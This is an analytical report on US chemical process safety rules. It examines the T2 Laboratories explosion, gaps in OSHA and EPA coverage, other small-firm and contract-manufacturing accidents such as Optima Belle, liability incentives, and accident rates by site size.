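In June 2008 OSHA cited T2 for having no backup water supply for the reactor, no blast-resistant control room and inadequate emergency plans, according to Claims Journal's *Feds Cite Florida Chemical Plant in Fatal Blast* (2008). OSHA proposed fines of $12,650. T2's lawyer said the company had complied with all laws and would dispute some of the citations. However, FastDOL's *T2 Laboratories, Inc*, a profile that a private website compiled from federal enforcement records, shows no violations or penalties. OSHA may have withdrawn the citations, or the website may have missed them.

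Because PSM did not apply, the most likely legal basis for the first two citations is OSHA's general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. The clause has no list of chemicals and no threshold quantity. To use it, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. T2's owners knew that the first step could overheat, and a second water supply was feasible. A citation for the runaway with diglyme would have been harder to justify. The owners probably did not know about that hazard, so OSHA would have had to show that the industry recognised it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had found in 2002 that the industry had no agreed standard on reactive hazards that OSHA could point to in such a case.

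The EPA also has a general duty clause, which may matter more here. It applies to sites that handle extremely hazardous substances, whether or not RMP covers them, and requires owners to identify hazards "using appropriate hazard assessment techniques". Since MCMT is such a substance, T2 seems to have had a legal duty to assess its hazards. In its 2002 study, the Board interpreted the clause as covering all hazards at a site, including reactive ones. A lawyer might have argued that the clause concerns releases of the listed substance and that Batch 175 exploded before it contained any MCMT, but there was MCMT in storage nearby. The Board's analysis of the rules that applied to T2 does not mention the clause.

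The detailed rules did not reach T2, but the general ones probably did. This made little difference in practice, because a general duty does not specify which test an inexperienced firm should run, and by 2002 the EPA had used its power to issue orders under the general duty clause in only one situation involving a reactive hazard.

### Whether anyone checked

FastDOL lists only one OSHA inspection of T2, which followed the accident. This suggests that OSHA had not visited the company before, in more than eleven years, but the evidence is not strong. The website matches records by name and location and gives only the address that T2 moved to after 2001, so it may have missed inspections at an earlier address. It also does not list the 2008 citations, which is another reason for caution.

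The fire department's prevention division had inspected T2 before the explosion. But fire inspectors work largely from a company's report of the chemicals it stores, and T2's danger came from how it used them.

There is little evidence on how often OSHA inspects small chemical sites. OSHA's *Inspection Detail* for Hampton Laboratories, a Florida firm, shows that the Jacksonville office planned a visit in 1984 but closed the case without an inspection because the firm had ten or fewer employees. T2 had 12 employees in 2007, so it would have been just over that limit. Large sites can also go uninspected for a long time. After an explosion at the Williams Olefins plant in Louisiana, ISHN's *No OSHA inspections for 20 years at La. chemical plant that exploded* (2013) relayed a news site's finding that OSHA had not inspected the plant for at least two decades. These two cases don't establish how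 often OSHA inspects small or large sites, so they can't show that regulators neglect small sites in particular.

Any lack of inspections mattered less at T2 than the gap in how the rules defined hazards. An inspector checking compliance with PSM in 2006 would have found that it did not apply. The inspector might have noticed the missing emergency plans or the single water pipe, and could then have tried to use the general duty clause, but nothing in the detailed rules would have led the inspector to the diglyme.

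### What the owners could have known

T2's owners did not know about the second reaction, and they either did not know or did not use the standard method for finding such reactions.

They had some excuse for the first, since the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found nothing in print on the reactive hazards of making MCMT. One company that investigators visited for the Board's 2002 study had a database of over 60,000 reactive test results, but the companies surveyed did not usually share such results, citing legal liability, trade secrets and the need for an expert to interpret the data. A newcomer can therefore copy a product from expired patents without getting any of the first producer's safety knowledge.

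The second part is harder to excuse. By 2007, OSHA, the EPA and industry bodies offered free guidance on reactive hazards, including a whole book online. Two consultants had also given T2 relevant advice. One, a design consultant, called for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a process part by part and asks what would happen if something deviated from the plan. At T2, the team would at some point have asked what would happen if cooling failed in the first step. The temperature would rise, but nobody at T2 could have said how far without a test. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that a thorough HAZOP would probably have shown that a test was needed.

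The other consultant, the environmental specialist who prepared the reports to emergency planners, told T2 which OSHA requirements were likely to apply and advised it to hire someone with OSHA expertise. Investigators found no documents showing that T2 acted on this advice. The fire destroyed the company's on-site records, so the lack of documents is weaker evidence than it would normally be. But one owner survived and spoke to the investigators, and he would probably have remembered a full hazard study.

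T2's technical staff included the owner who died, a plant manager with a chemical engineering background, and two more chemical engineers hired in 2006. That is a lot of engineers for a company of 12, yet none of them saw that the reactor could explode. Their training may be part of the reason. A 2006 survey of 180 US chemical engineering departments found that only 11% required a process safety course for a bachelor's degree, and another 13% offered one as an option. A large company can make up for gaps in training with specialists and colleagues who have seen things go wrong. T2's size and inexperience probably both mattered here, and their effects are hard to separate.

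### The 167 accidents

The accident at T2 had many precedents. In a 2002 study, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined 167 serious reactive accidents from 1980 to 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people, and nearly 50 affected the public through injuries, evacuations or orders to stay indoors. Runaway reactions accounted for 35%, and another 36% happened because incompatible chemicals came into contact, often in storage or during a delivery.

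The Board then checked whether the two rules covered the chemicals involved:

| Rule | Chemicals covered | Chemicals not covered | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| RMP | 20% | 60% | 20% |

These figures are good evidence of a hazard-definition gap. The gap affected large companies too. The NFPA had not rated the chemicals in Morton International's 1998 accident, so OSHA had not listed them as reactive. The figures are much weaker evidence about size thresholds. The Board counted a chemical as covered if it was on OSHA's list or met the definition of flammable, but it usually could not tell whether the site held enough for PSM to apply. Some of the 30% may therefore also have been outside the rule because the site held too little of the chemical.

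People who quote "more than half" also tend to leave out the study's limits. It applied the rules to every accident, including those before PSM began in 1992, so it measures how well the lists match the dangers, not how often firms escaped a rule in force at the time. Nor does it show that unlisted chemicals are more dangerous than listed ones. OSHA lists 131 distinct chemicals, while national and international regulations together list over 200,000. If OSHA's few, together with the flammables, account for 30% of serious reactive accidents, then OSHA probably did choose substances that are more dangerous than average, but the rest together still cause many accidents. The Board warned that its data were too incomplete to support accident rates or trends.

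However, in over 90% of the 167 cases, the hazard was already documented in literature available to chemical companies. The Board had information about causes for only 37 accidents, and the hazard was previously unknown in just one of those. More than 60% of the 37 involved poor practices for identifying or evaluating hazards. On this evidence, the usual problem is that nobody at the plant looked for the hazard, whether or not the law required it.

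The two findings are compatible because a rule can make people look for information, which is presumably why the Board asked for wider coverage after finding that the information was available. But PSM was weak on this point even where it applied. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards*, John Murphy, who led the study, said federal workplace rules contained few specifics on reviewing information about reactive hazards.

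T2 fits this pattern only in part. A search for the hazards of making MCMT would have found nothing useful, though one for sodium and diglyme might have found the 1960 patent that T2 already had.

### What PSM would have required

If PSM had covered T2's first step from the start, the company would have needed a safety programme with 14 elements, several of which are directly relevant to what went wrong.

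| PSM requirement | What T2 did | What compliance might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Written data on reactivity and thermal stability, with safe limits and the consequences of exceeding them | Its laboratory tests stopped at 380°F | The owners would have had to say what happened above their upper limit |
| A written basis for the design of the relief system | It could produce no documents on the rupture disk | A reviewer could have asked why the design ignored a runaway |
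| A hazard analysis by a qualified team, with a record of how the firm resolved each finding | It apparently never did the HAZOP | The team would probably have called for testing |
| A review before any significant change | It made batches a third larger without any recorded analysis | T2 would have had to recheck the cooling and the vent before Batch 42 |
| Maintenance of critical equipment | It ran cooling parts until they broke | Cooling failures would have been rarer |

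The last two rows do not depend on anyone discovering the second reaction. Maintaining its valves and reviewing the larger batches would have made T2 safer even if its owners had still believed that a fire was the worst that could happen.

It is less certain that PSM would have led T2 to discover the hazard. PSM does not specify what reactivity data a company must collect, and it lets companies use safety data sheets to the extent that they contain the required information. OSHA has cautioned that these sheets do not always cover the hazards of mixing chemicals. T2 could have collected sheets on its separate ingredients without learning how sodium and diglyme behave together at 390°F. PSM also does not explicitly require the hazard analysis team to look at reactive hazards. Morton, which had far greater resources, assessed its dye process in 1990 and again five years later without considering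 a runaway reaction either time. In 1999, an explosion killed five people at Concept Sciences, a Pennsylvania firm working with hydroxylamine, although that chemical was on OSHA's list.

Two Democratic members of Congress, George Miller and Lynn Woolsey, wrote to OSHA that if it had revised PSM as the Board recommended in 2002, the new version would "most likely" have covered T2's process, and that compliance "might have prevented" the explosion. The EHS Today headline, *House Letter States OSHA Could Have Prevented T2 Blast*, is firmer than the letter. The revision would have significantly changed the rule's content. The Board wanted hazard analyses to consider how fast a reaction makes heat and gas, the highest temperature at which the mixture stays stable, and the consequences of a runaway, and T2 had failed to ask very similar questions.

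T2 ignored two consultants, but its mixed record gives some reason to think it would have obeyed a rule. The company paid for a survey of its legal obligations, registered its tanks, applied for a storm water permit and sent in its yearly reports, with one serious omission. It seems to have treated the HAZOP as advice it was free to decline. A legal requirement would have been harder to put off, and PSM would have required T2 to record what it did about each finding. However, T2 was missing permits, and there is no sign that it dealt with the OSHA requirements its consultant had listed, some of which were probably binding.

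If the OSHA rule had covered T2, the explosion would have been less likely. The reduction in risk would probably have been large if T2 had brought in a competent team for the hazard analysis, and much smaller if it had filled in the forms itself. The owners would also have had to find out that the rule applied to them, and the environmental specialist they had paid to survey their legal duties told them to ask somebody else about OSHA.

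## Other small-firm accidents and hazardous work done under contract

T2 fell outside both PSM and RMP, and nobody at the company understood the reaction that destroyed it. Other accidents at small chemical firms resemble T2 more in this lack of understanding than in falling outside the rules. In two of the four small-firm cases below, regulators or investigators held that PSM, RMP or both already applied.

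| Accident | Firm | Process | Harm | PSM or RMP | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sciences, Pennsylvania, 1999 | About 20 employees | Distilling hydroxylamine, used in making computer chips | 5 killed, 14 injured | OSHA applied PSM, but a court found the rule ambiguous | Non-compliance |
| MFG Chemical, Georgia, 2004 | About 35 employees | Making triallyl cyanurate, used in rubber | 154 treated for exposure, nobody killed | Both | Non-compliance and knowledge gap |
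| Synthron, North Carolina, 2006 | Fewer than 20 employees | Making acrylic additives for paint | 1 killed, 14 injured | Uncertain | Knowledge gap |
| Optima Belle, West Virginia, 2020 | 29 employees | Drying a chlorine disinfectant | 1 killed | Neither | Hazard-definition gap and knowledge gap |
| Morton International, New Jersey, 1998 | Large company | Making a dye | 9 injured | Neither | Hazard-definition gap and knowledge gap |
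| Accurate Energetic Systems, Tennessee, 2025 | Mid-sized company | Making explosives | 16 killed | PSM | No gap in coverage |

A handful of cases can show whether wider coverage would have been enough, but not how common each gap is, because investigators choose which accidents to study.

### Small firms that the rules reached

Concept Sciences was distilling its first commercial batch of hydroxylamine at a new plant near Allentown when a tank exploded on February 19, 1999. The blast killed four Concept Sciences employees and a manager at the business next door. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The Explosion at Concept Sciences* (2002), hydroxylamine has about as much explosive energy per pound as TNT. The company had warned in its safety data sheet of an explosion above a concentration of about 70%, but its process concentrated the liquid in the tank to more than 85%, and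 the reading was 86% an hour before the explosion.

So the company knew about the danger, at least in outline. It had listed remote operation, blowout walls and shielding as safeguards in a one-page hazard analysis, but adopted none of them.

PSM applies to hydroxylamine in quantities of 2,500 pounds or more. The tank started with about 9,000 pounds of a 30% solution, or 2,700 pounds of hydroxylamine not counting the water, which is only 8% above the threshold. OSHA cited the company for multiple PSM violations. It proposed fines of $641,200 and settled for $250,000, according to EHS Today's *Concept Sciences, OSHA Reach Settlement Agreement* (2001). Federal prosecutors also charged the company's president, but a court dismissed the case because the rule was ambiguous about whether it covered the process, even though OSHA had listed hydroxylamine by name.

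On April 12, 2004, a reaction ran out of control at MFG Chemical during the company's first production batch of triallyl cyanurate. The main ingredient was allyl alcohol, which is toxic and flammable. The reactor vented toxic vapour for nearly eight hours, and more than 200 families had to leave their homes. Police officers without breathing equipment went door to door to warn them, and some of the officers ended up in hospital.

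A hose connected the reactor to a tank beside it that held 35,000 pounds of allyl alcohol. The threshold for this chemical is 10,000 pounds under PSM and 15,000 under RMP. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Vapor Cloud Release* (2006) reports that MFG's managers considered PSM but concluded that they could avoid it, because they planned to keep less than 10,000 pounds in the reactor and believed that the tank qualified for the exemption for flammable liquids in storage. They "overlooked" RMP. The Board concluded that MFG should have implemented both programmes before the allyl alcohol arrived. The company later agreed to pay $270,000 in civil penalties, according to ISHN's *MFG Chemical agrees to pay civil penalty for toxic explosion* (2009).

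MFG is the clearest case here of a firm arranging its work around a threshold quantity. It also appears on a list the Board published in 2023 of 12 accidents since 2002 that involved reactive chemicals outside both rules. The Board probably classified the accident by MFG's product, which neither rule names, and left out the allyl alcohol, which both rules cover. Counting accidents from that list will therefore somewhat overstate the gap in coverage.

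The same list leaves out Synthron, which suggests that one of the rules did apply there, but the MFG case makes this weak evidence. Synthron made its additives in flammable solvents, so PSM coverage would have depended on whether the process held at least 10,000 pounds of those solvents.

A customer ordered slightly more of an additive than a normal batch would yield, so Synthron's managers enlarged the recipe to fill the order in one batch. According to the Board's Synthron investigation, they put all the extra monomer, the ingredient that reacts, into the reactor at the start, and the condenser could not keep up. Solvent vapour escaped into the building and exploded. As with T2's larger batches, the change must have looked like ordinary production planning, which is partly why nobody treated it as a safety decision.

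### Large companies and covered processes

Morton International's researchers had tested its dye process years before the 1998 accident and found a second reaction, a violent decomposition at high temperature. But the Board found that the safety information Morton gave its Paterson plant described only the intended reaction, and the people running the reactor did not know about the decomposition.

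T2 never had the crucial test result, while Morton's laboratory had it but the result didn't reach the plant. Morton's larger size gave it a better chance of finding the hazard, but didn't guarantee that the people who needed the finding would receive it.

Until 1999 a Japanese company, Nissin Chemical, was the world's only supplier of the concentrated hydroxylamine solution that Concept Sciences was trying to make. Nissin had far more experience with the product than Concept Sciences, but its own plant exploded in June 2000, more than a year after the explosion in Pennsylvania. The solution was at a concentration of 85%, and the explosion killed four people and injured 58.

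A recent accident counts more directly against the view that coverage is the main problem. On October 10, 2025, an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems, an explosives maker in rural Tennessee, killed 16 people. PSM applies to the manufacture of explosives in any quantity, so the deaths can't be explained by a missing chemical or a high threshold. The fact that PSM applied doesn't show whether the company complied, whether inspectors were checking, or whether PSM demands enough of explosives makers, but a longer list of chemicals wouldn't fix a failure in any of these.

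These cases don't show that coverage is unimportant. The 12 accidents that the Board lists as outside the rules killed 29 people, a serious toll that doesn't change if MFG, where nobody died, is left out. The list also includes a 2008 accident that killed two people at Bayer CropScience, part of one of the world's largest chemical groups. But in T2 and nearly all the other cases, the people running the process did not understand how it could fail, or did not act on what they knew.

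### How hazardous work moves to small firms

A contract manufacturer, or toll manufacturer, processes a chemical for a client, which usually keeps ownership of the product. This often makes sense because the client may have no suitable reactor, and the contractor can spread the cost of one over many customers.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the client knows the chemical and the contractor knows the vessel, but whether a reaction runs away depends on both. The client has to write down everything relevant about the chemical, and the contractor has to notice if anything is missing, which is hard if it has never handled the chemical before. The contractor's laboratory may also be equipped to check the quality of the product but not to measure how the mixture behaves when it overheats.

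MFG was better equipped, with three PhD chemists and a 30-gallon reactor for trial batches. But it used its laboratory work to raise the yield and cut costs. The production reactor held 4,000 gallons, about 133 times as much as the trial reactor, so each gallon had only about a fifth of the cooling surface. MFG calculated the cooling needed for a later step, neutralising acid in the mixture, but not for the main reaction.

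MFG's client, GP Chemical, knew more about that danger. It had made the product once in a three-litre flask, learned that the reaction gave off a lot of heat, and told MFG to add the ingredients slowly. MFG's written procedure set no limit on the rate, and on the day of the accident its operators raised the pressure to speed up the transfer. GP Chemical did not know about this. It had seen a different procedure from the one MFG used, and the agreement between the two firms let MFG keep improvements to the catalyst secret. Neither firm found the published accounts of earlier accidents with the same product.

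GP Chemical, which gave MFG the dangerous job, was itself small, with three full-time employees. The large company involved was Lyondell, the only US maker of allyl alcohol. Before agreeing to deliver the chemical, Lyondell sent three people to MFG for about three hours. They used a checklist from Lyondell's European business that did not mention PSM or RMP, and none of them knew that RMP applied to allyl alcohol. Lyondell could have used the visit to tell MFG about the legal requirements at almost no cost.

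The same pattern appeared in 1995, when an explosion killed five workers at Napp Technologies, a New Jersey firm that was blending chemicals for another company, Technic. The EPA and OSHA investigated together and reported that poor communication between the two companies had led to an inadequate hazard review. Two of the firms in the table also took on hazardous work with a customer's backing or on its behalf. Concept Sciences bought equipment with $350,000 from its main customer, Ashland Chemical. Ashland reviewed the process and called one proposed building "not a good location for a chemical process." Concept Sciences later chose a similar building elsewhere.

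### Optima Belle

The explosion at Optima Belle is the best-documented example of safety information being lost between a client and a contractor. Clearon, an established producer of chlorine disinfectants, wanted to remove the water from one of its products, sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, to make a stronger version. Demand for disinfectants had risen during the pandemic. In August 2020 Clearon asked a broker, Richman Chemical, to find a contractor for full-scale production, and gave the timing as "Immediate".

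Clearon had previously dried the chemical in a fluidised bed, which blows hot air up through the powder at atmospheric pressure, so any gas that forms can escape. Richman proposed using Optima Belle, whose steam-heated rotating dryer was a sealed pressure vessel. Clearon replied that this "could be viable". According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023), none of the three companies thoroughly examined the possible effects of changing dryers.

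Clearon then sent Optima Belle technical information, including a safety data sheet that gave the decomposition temperature as 240 to 250°C and stated that hazardous reactions "Will not occur". Optima Belle's steam could heat the dryer to 130°C at most, so its engineers believed they had a margin of at least 110 degrees and regarded the process as inherently safe.

Tests after the accident showed that the chemical begins a runaway reaction at about 81°C in a closed container. Optima Belle had planned to heat it to 120°C, almost 40 degrees higher, so its supposed safety margin of 110 degrees did not exist.

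Clearon had the right information. A 1989 paper by Olin, a former owner of the business, contained test data on the chemical and described how it decomposes. Clearon did not send it. The company told investigators that the paper would have duplicated a 1968 study that it did send, but the older study dealt with the dried product and not with the raw material. The two behave very differently:

| Test result in a sealed cell | Raw material | Dried product |
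|---|---|---|
| Temperature at which self-heating began | 82°C | 118°C |
| Time from then to the fastest reaction | 0.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Energy released per gram | 1,077 joules | 434 joules |

An engineer who planned for the dried product would expect to have hours to notice a problem, but with the raw material there were about 12 minutes.

The omission was probably an accident. A single Clearon employee had put the package together, and more than a year after the explosion he told investigators that he knew of no such tests on the raw material. He apparently did not know the paper existed, though it had survived three decades and at least two changes of ownership. Clearon had never used a contractor before and had no procedure for collecting safety information or passing it to one.

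The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also held Optima Belle responsible. The package included an instruction never to store the chemical above 60°C. Nobody explained why a substance that supposedly decomposed at 240°C had to stay so cool, and Optima Belle did not ask. Its staff searched three public sources and found little. A European registration file warned against storing the chemical in metal containers because they could explode if heated. Clearon belonged to the industry committee that submitted the file. One of Clearon's competitors also warned on its data sheet that heating the chemical above 80°C could start a self-sustaining decomposition.

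Nobody tried the new method on a small scale. Clearon had suggested starting with one sack, about 2,200 pounds, but the first trial used 8,820 pounds. On December 8, 2020, the batch heated slowly at first, and Clearon's representatives went home at 5:30 pm. That evening, workers saw dark specks in the powder. They suspected corrosion, turned off the steam and stopped the dryer to inspect the valves. The temperature kept rising with the steam off. At about 9:20 pm, the liquid that cleaned the exhaust gases began to turn acidic, probably because chlorine was coming off the batch. The workers saw this as a threat to their environmental permit and added caustic soda. Some 20 minutes later, the temperature and pressure rose sharply and the dryer exploded, killing one employee.

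Neither PSM nor RMP covered the chemical. The Board argued that coverage could have prevented the accident, but the case supports that view less than it seems to, because Optima Belle had voluntarily done a hazard analysis, one of PSM's main requirements. The analysis even raised the right question, whether the dryer's relief valve could cope with a self-sustaining decomposition. Two employees discussed it and marked the item as complete without doing any calculation. The dryer had a three-inch relief opening, and the Board later estimated that it might have needed a 30-inch one, with a hundred times the area. An opening that size would hardly have fitted on the vessel, so a simple calculation might have ended the project.

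The records that PSM requires might have made the two employees more careful, but they would still have been working from a data sheet that was wrong by about 160 degrees. Someone would have had to get the 1989 paper out of Clearon's files or test the powder to correct it.

The Board made recommendations to all three companies, including the broker, which had done little except introduce the other two and check that Clearon sent a package. Progress has been slow, but in June 2026 the Board accepted that Clearon had made the changes it had requested to the safety data sheet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2026-39* (2026). The Board has also closed its recommendation that Clearon adopt a process safety management system, according to its *Board Action Report Notation Item 2026-40*.

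### The judgment-proof problem

Contracting out can be dangerous not only because information gets lost, but also because the contractor may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Even if both firms knew everything, the threat of a lawsuit would deter such a contractor less, because it can't lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

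Suppose a precaution costs $400,000 and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $100 million in harm. It prevents an expected loss of $1 million, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. Now suppose the firm has $10 million in assets. An accident would bankrupt it, but it could lose at most $10 million, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only 1% of that, or $100,000. A firm that cares only about money would therefore not buy the precaution.

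In general, if the precaution costs c and lowers the chance of an accident by Δp, a firm with assets A that could cause harm H will buy it only if

Δp × min(A, H) > c

In this example the firm would need assets of more than $40 million. With less than that, the threat of a worse accident doesn't change its incentives, so it would spend no more to prevent $1 billion in harm than to prevent $100 million.

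The example assumes strict liability, in which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell showed that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, in which a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, it saves the firm 1% of its assets on average. Under negligence, it saves 2%, because the firm is no longer liable if an accident happens. The precaution becomes worthwhile at $20 million in assets instead of $40 million, though the firm with $10 million still won't buy it.

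Fines after an accident are usually too small to give firms much more reason to prevent one. OSHA's penalties against Optima Belle were $12,288, while the company estimated the damage to its property at $33.1 million. Even a $250,000 fine, the amount Concept Sciences paid, adds only $2,500 to the expected cost of a 1% risk of an accident.

By the same arithmetic, a large company can gain by contracting out hazardous work. In the first example, where the precaution removes the risk entirely, a company with more than $100 million in assets that did the work itself would pay $400,000 for the precaution to avoid an expected $1 million in damages. A contractor with $10 million would skip the precaution and face an expected loss of $100,000. It could therefore offer to do the work for up to $300,000 less, and both firms could gain while society lost $600,000. A rule that exempts small firms from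 an expensive duty gives them a similar advantage, so outsourcing also matters for AI training. This calculation holds only if victims can't sue the client. A client that expects courts to hold it responsible has much less to gain.

### Evidence that liability moves hazardous work

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared the growth of small companies across US industries, using workers' exposure to carcinogens as a measure of hazard. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

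That is a very large effect, and the evidence for it is indirect. A count of small firms doesn't show why people founded them, and many other things changed in American industry during those years. The study also concerned diseases that take decades to appear. A small firm may have closed long before its former workers fall ill, so it offers especially good protection against that kind of claim. After an explosion, the victims can sue at once, although they still can't collect more than the firm has.

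Later research supports the mechanism better than it supports the 20% figure. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studies a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape their obligations through bankruptcy. Small producers cut their output and caused less environmental damage, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, examines a Supreme Court decision that gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9%. Both studies compare firms before and after a change in the law, which provides stronger evidence than counting small companies, but neither measures explosions or contract manufacturing.

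The accident investigations contain little evidence that companies gave the work to small firms to avoid liability. Clearon wanted a product quickly and needed a firm with a suitable dryer. GP Chemical was itself tiny. T2 began making its gasoline additive because a distributor asked it to. But investigators were looking for the causes of explosions, and a company that contracts out a process to protect its assets is unlikely to say so.

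The judgment-proof problem could help to explain why Concept Sciences did not pay for safeguards that its own analysis had identified. It explains T2 poorly, because one of the owners died in the explosion and so had far more at stake than the company's assets. Limited liability may still matter earlier, when a firm like T2 decides whether to pay for a laboratory test. A firm that can lose only $10 million has less reason to spend money looking for a danger that could cost other people $100 million.

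## Whether small chemical sites are more dangerous

A worker at a small chemical site is more likely to get hurt in a release than a worker at a large one, but a small site is much less likely to have a release. People who argue about small operators often quote only the first fact.

OSHA says in its guide for small businesses that employers with 1 to 25 employees are 47 times more likely to have a release "per employee" than facilities with 1,500 or more, and 17 times more likely to have an injury. A law firm's summary, *OSHA Issues Chemical Process Safety Management Reports for Small Businesses* (National Law Review, 2017), repeats both figures. A reader who misses "per employee" will conclude that a small plant is 47 times as likely to have an accident as a big one, when the big plant is actually more likely to have one.

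### The same data, counted by site

The figures come from Mannan, West and colleagues (2004), in *Process Safety Issues for Small Businesses*, who used the accident histories that companies filed with the EPA under RMP for 1994 to 1999. A release counted if it involved a listed chemical in a covered process and caused serious harm on site or certain kinds of known harm off site. Their table gives the raw totals for each size of site, so anyone can work out other rates from it:

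| Employees at the site | Sites | Releases in five years | Releases per 10,000 employees | Releases per 100 sites | Injuries per release | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 912 | 14 | – | 2 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 1–25 | 8,136 | 306 | 42.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 26–99 | 1,959 | 221 | 21.9 | 11 | 1.2 | 15% |
| 100–199 | 934 | 184 | 14.1 | 20 | 1.1 | 12% |
| 200–399 | 889 | 264 | 10.6 | 30 | 1.4 | 18% |
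| 400–599 | 441 | 158 | 7.4 | 36 | 1.8 | 11% |
| 600–999 | 407 | 142 | 4.6 | 35 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 1,000–1,499 | 205 | 109 | 4.5 | 53 | 2.3 | 7% |
| 1,500 or more | 192 | 80 | 0.9 | 42 | 3.4 | 5% |

Per site, the largest group had about 11 times as many releases as the group with 1 to 25 employees. Per employee, it had about one forty-seventh as many. Both are correct, because

releases per employee = releases per site ÷ employees per site

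The average site in the 1–25 group had about nine employees, and the average site in the largest group had about 4,600, or 519 times as many. Dividing 519 by 11 gives 47, so the famous figure mostly reflects how many people work at a very large site. Many of them probably work in offices, workshops or packing halls, well away from the chemicals.

Mannan and colleagues describe the consequences of a release as about equally severe at small and large sites. But injuries per release seem to differ in their totals, from 1.2 in the 1–25 group to 3.4 in the largest group. This may only be because more people were nearby at the larger sites.

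### Workers, neighbours and inspectors

The rate per employee is the right measure of a worker's risk. Sites with 1 to 25 employees had about one injury a year for every 950 employees, compared with one for every 16,000 at the largest sites. A few of the injured were members of the public. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007), a study carried out with the EPA, counted 1,923 injured workers and 153 other injured people in the first round of filings. Risk also varies within a site, so an operator beside a reactor at a huge plant may face much more than the average of 1 in 16,000.

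The danger to a site's neighbours depends on how often it has a release and how far the harm spreads. At the rates in the table, a site with 1 to 25 employees would have a release about once in 130 years, and one of the largest sites about once in 12. A release at a small site led an average of 57 people to evacuate or stay indoors, compared with 37 at the largest sites. Mid-sized sites, with 100 to 599 employees, made up 16% of all sites but accounted for over 80% of the people evacuated or told to stay indoors.

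A few accidents account for much of these totals. In 1995 poisonous vapour escaped from a railway tank car at the Gaylord Chemical plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana. Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute 4,624 cases of medical treatment to this accident, about three quarters of the first round's total. In the table by Mannan and colleagues, only the group of sites with 26 to 99 employees has that many cases, so the plant must have been in that group. The accident that led to the most people being treated in those five years therefore happened at a fairly small site.

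A regulator deciding where to send inspectors needs the rate per site, because inspectors visit sites. If p is a site's chance of a release, f the fraction of that risk that a visit removes, and c the cost of the visit, then the benefit per dollar is

pf/c

The largest sites are 11 times as likely to have an accident. Visiting a small site can still be a better use of money if the visit costs less than an eleventh as much, or if it removes a much larger fraction of the risk. A larger reduction is plausible because a large site usually has its own safety staff, while a firm of nine people may have none. But the table doesn't give the cost of a visit or the fraction of risk it removes.

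The 47-times figure is most relevant when a large company is considering contracting out its hazardous work. Based on the table, one very large site with 4,600 jobs would have about 0.4 releases in five years, while about 520 small sites with the same total number of jobs would have about 20. This assumes the small sites would do the same work as the large one.

### What the small sites were

Among the sites with 25 or fewer employees, Mannan and colleagues classify 45% as wholesalers, 16% as water suppliers, 11% as sewage works and under 6% as chemical manufacturers. Nearly all the regulated chemicals at these sites were common ones such as ammonia, chlorine and propane. We can learn very little from a town waterworks with a few cylinders of chlorine about the danger at a firm running an unfamiliar reaction in a secondhand vessel.

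The release rate for small chemical manufacturers could be much higher than four per 100 sites. There were 628 of them with 25 or fewer employees, and they could have caused anywhere from none to all of the 320 releases at sites of that size. Their rate could therefore have been anywhere from zero to about 50 per 100, which is a little above the rate for the largest sites. The published totals don't allow a narrower range, and the upper figure is rough because the paper's breakdown by industry includes more sites than its table of accidents.

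The data also leave out the firms that matter most to the argument. T2 never had to file under RMP, so a similar explosion in the 1990s would have been missing from the table. The 1999 Concept Sciences explosion is certainly missing, because it killed five people and the table shows only three deaths in five years for all sites with 1 to 25 employees, that firm's size group. Including it would raise the group's total from three to eight. Mannan and colleagues also write that when small batches keep a speciality chemical company outside PSM, its managers take this as a sign that the hazards are less serious.

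The accident data probably also have a survivorship bias. Companies reported accidents from the previous five years when they filed their plans, so a company that had already gone out of business because of an explosion would not have reported it. An explosion is more likely to put a firm with one plant out of business than a company with 20.

Another problem is that the table counts employees at a site, not in the whole company. A depot with nine workers is in the smallest group even if an oil company owns it. Mannan and colleagues nevertheless call these sites small and medium-sized enterprises, and OSHA later called them employers and companies. The figures are also more than 25 years old.

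### Later studies of size

Kleindorfer and colleagues studied the same EPA filings in more detail. Of the 15,145 sites in the first round, 7.7% reported at least one accident in five years. The probability of reporting one rose from under 3% for sites with fewer than 10 employees to nearly 30% for those with 1,000, then levelled off. It seemed to fall above 5,000 employees, but there were too few such sites to be sure.

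They also scored each site by the listed chemicals it held:

H = Σ log₂(qᵢ/tᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the largest amount of chemical i on site and tᵢ is its threshold quantity. One chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, and so do five chemicals at twice their thresholds. Under 4% of the sites scoring below 5 had an accident, compared with about 40% of those scoring between 50 and 150. Sites with more employees tend to hold more chemicals, so head count may predict accidents partly because it reflects the size of the hazard. However, the score counts only chemicals on the EPA's list, so T2's reactor would have added nothing to it.

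Sites under PSM had a much higher risk of accidents than other sites in the data, and their size and chemicals explained only about half of the difference. Regulators chose the processes they thought most dangerous, and the score probably misses some of that danger, so the difference doesn't mean that PSM causes accidents.

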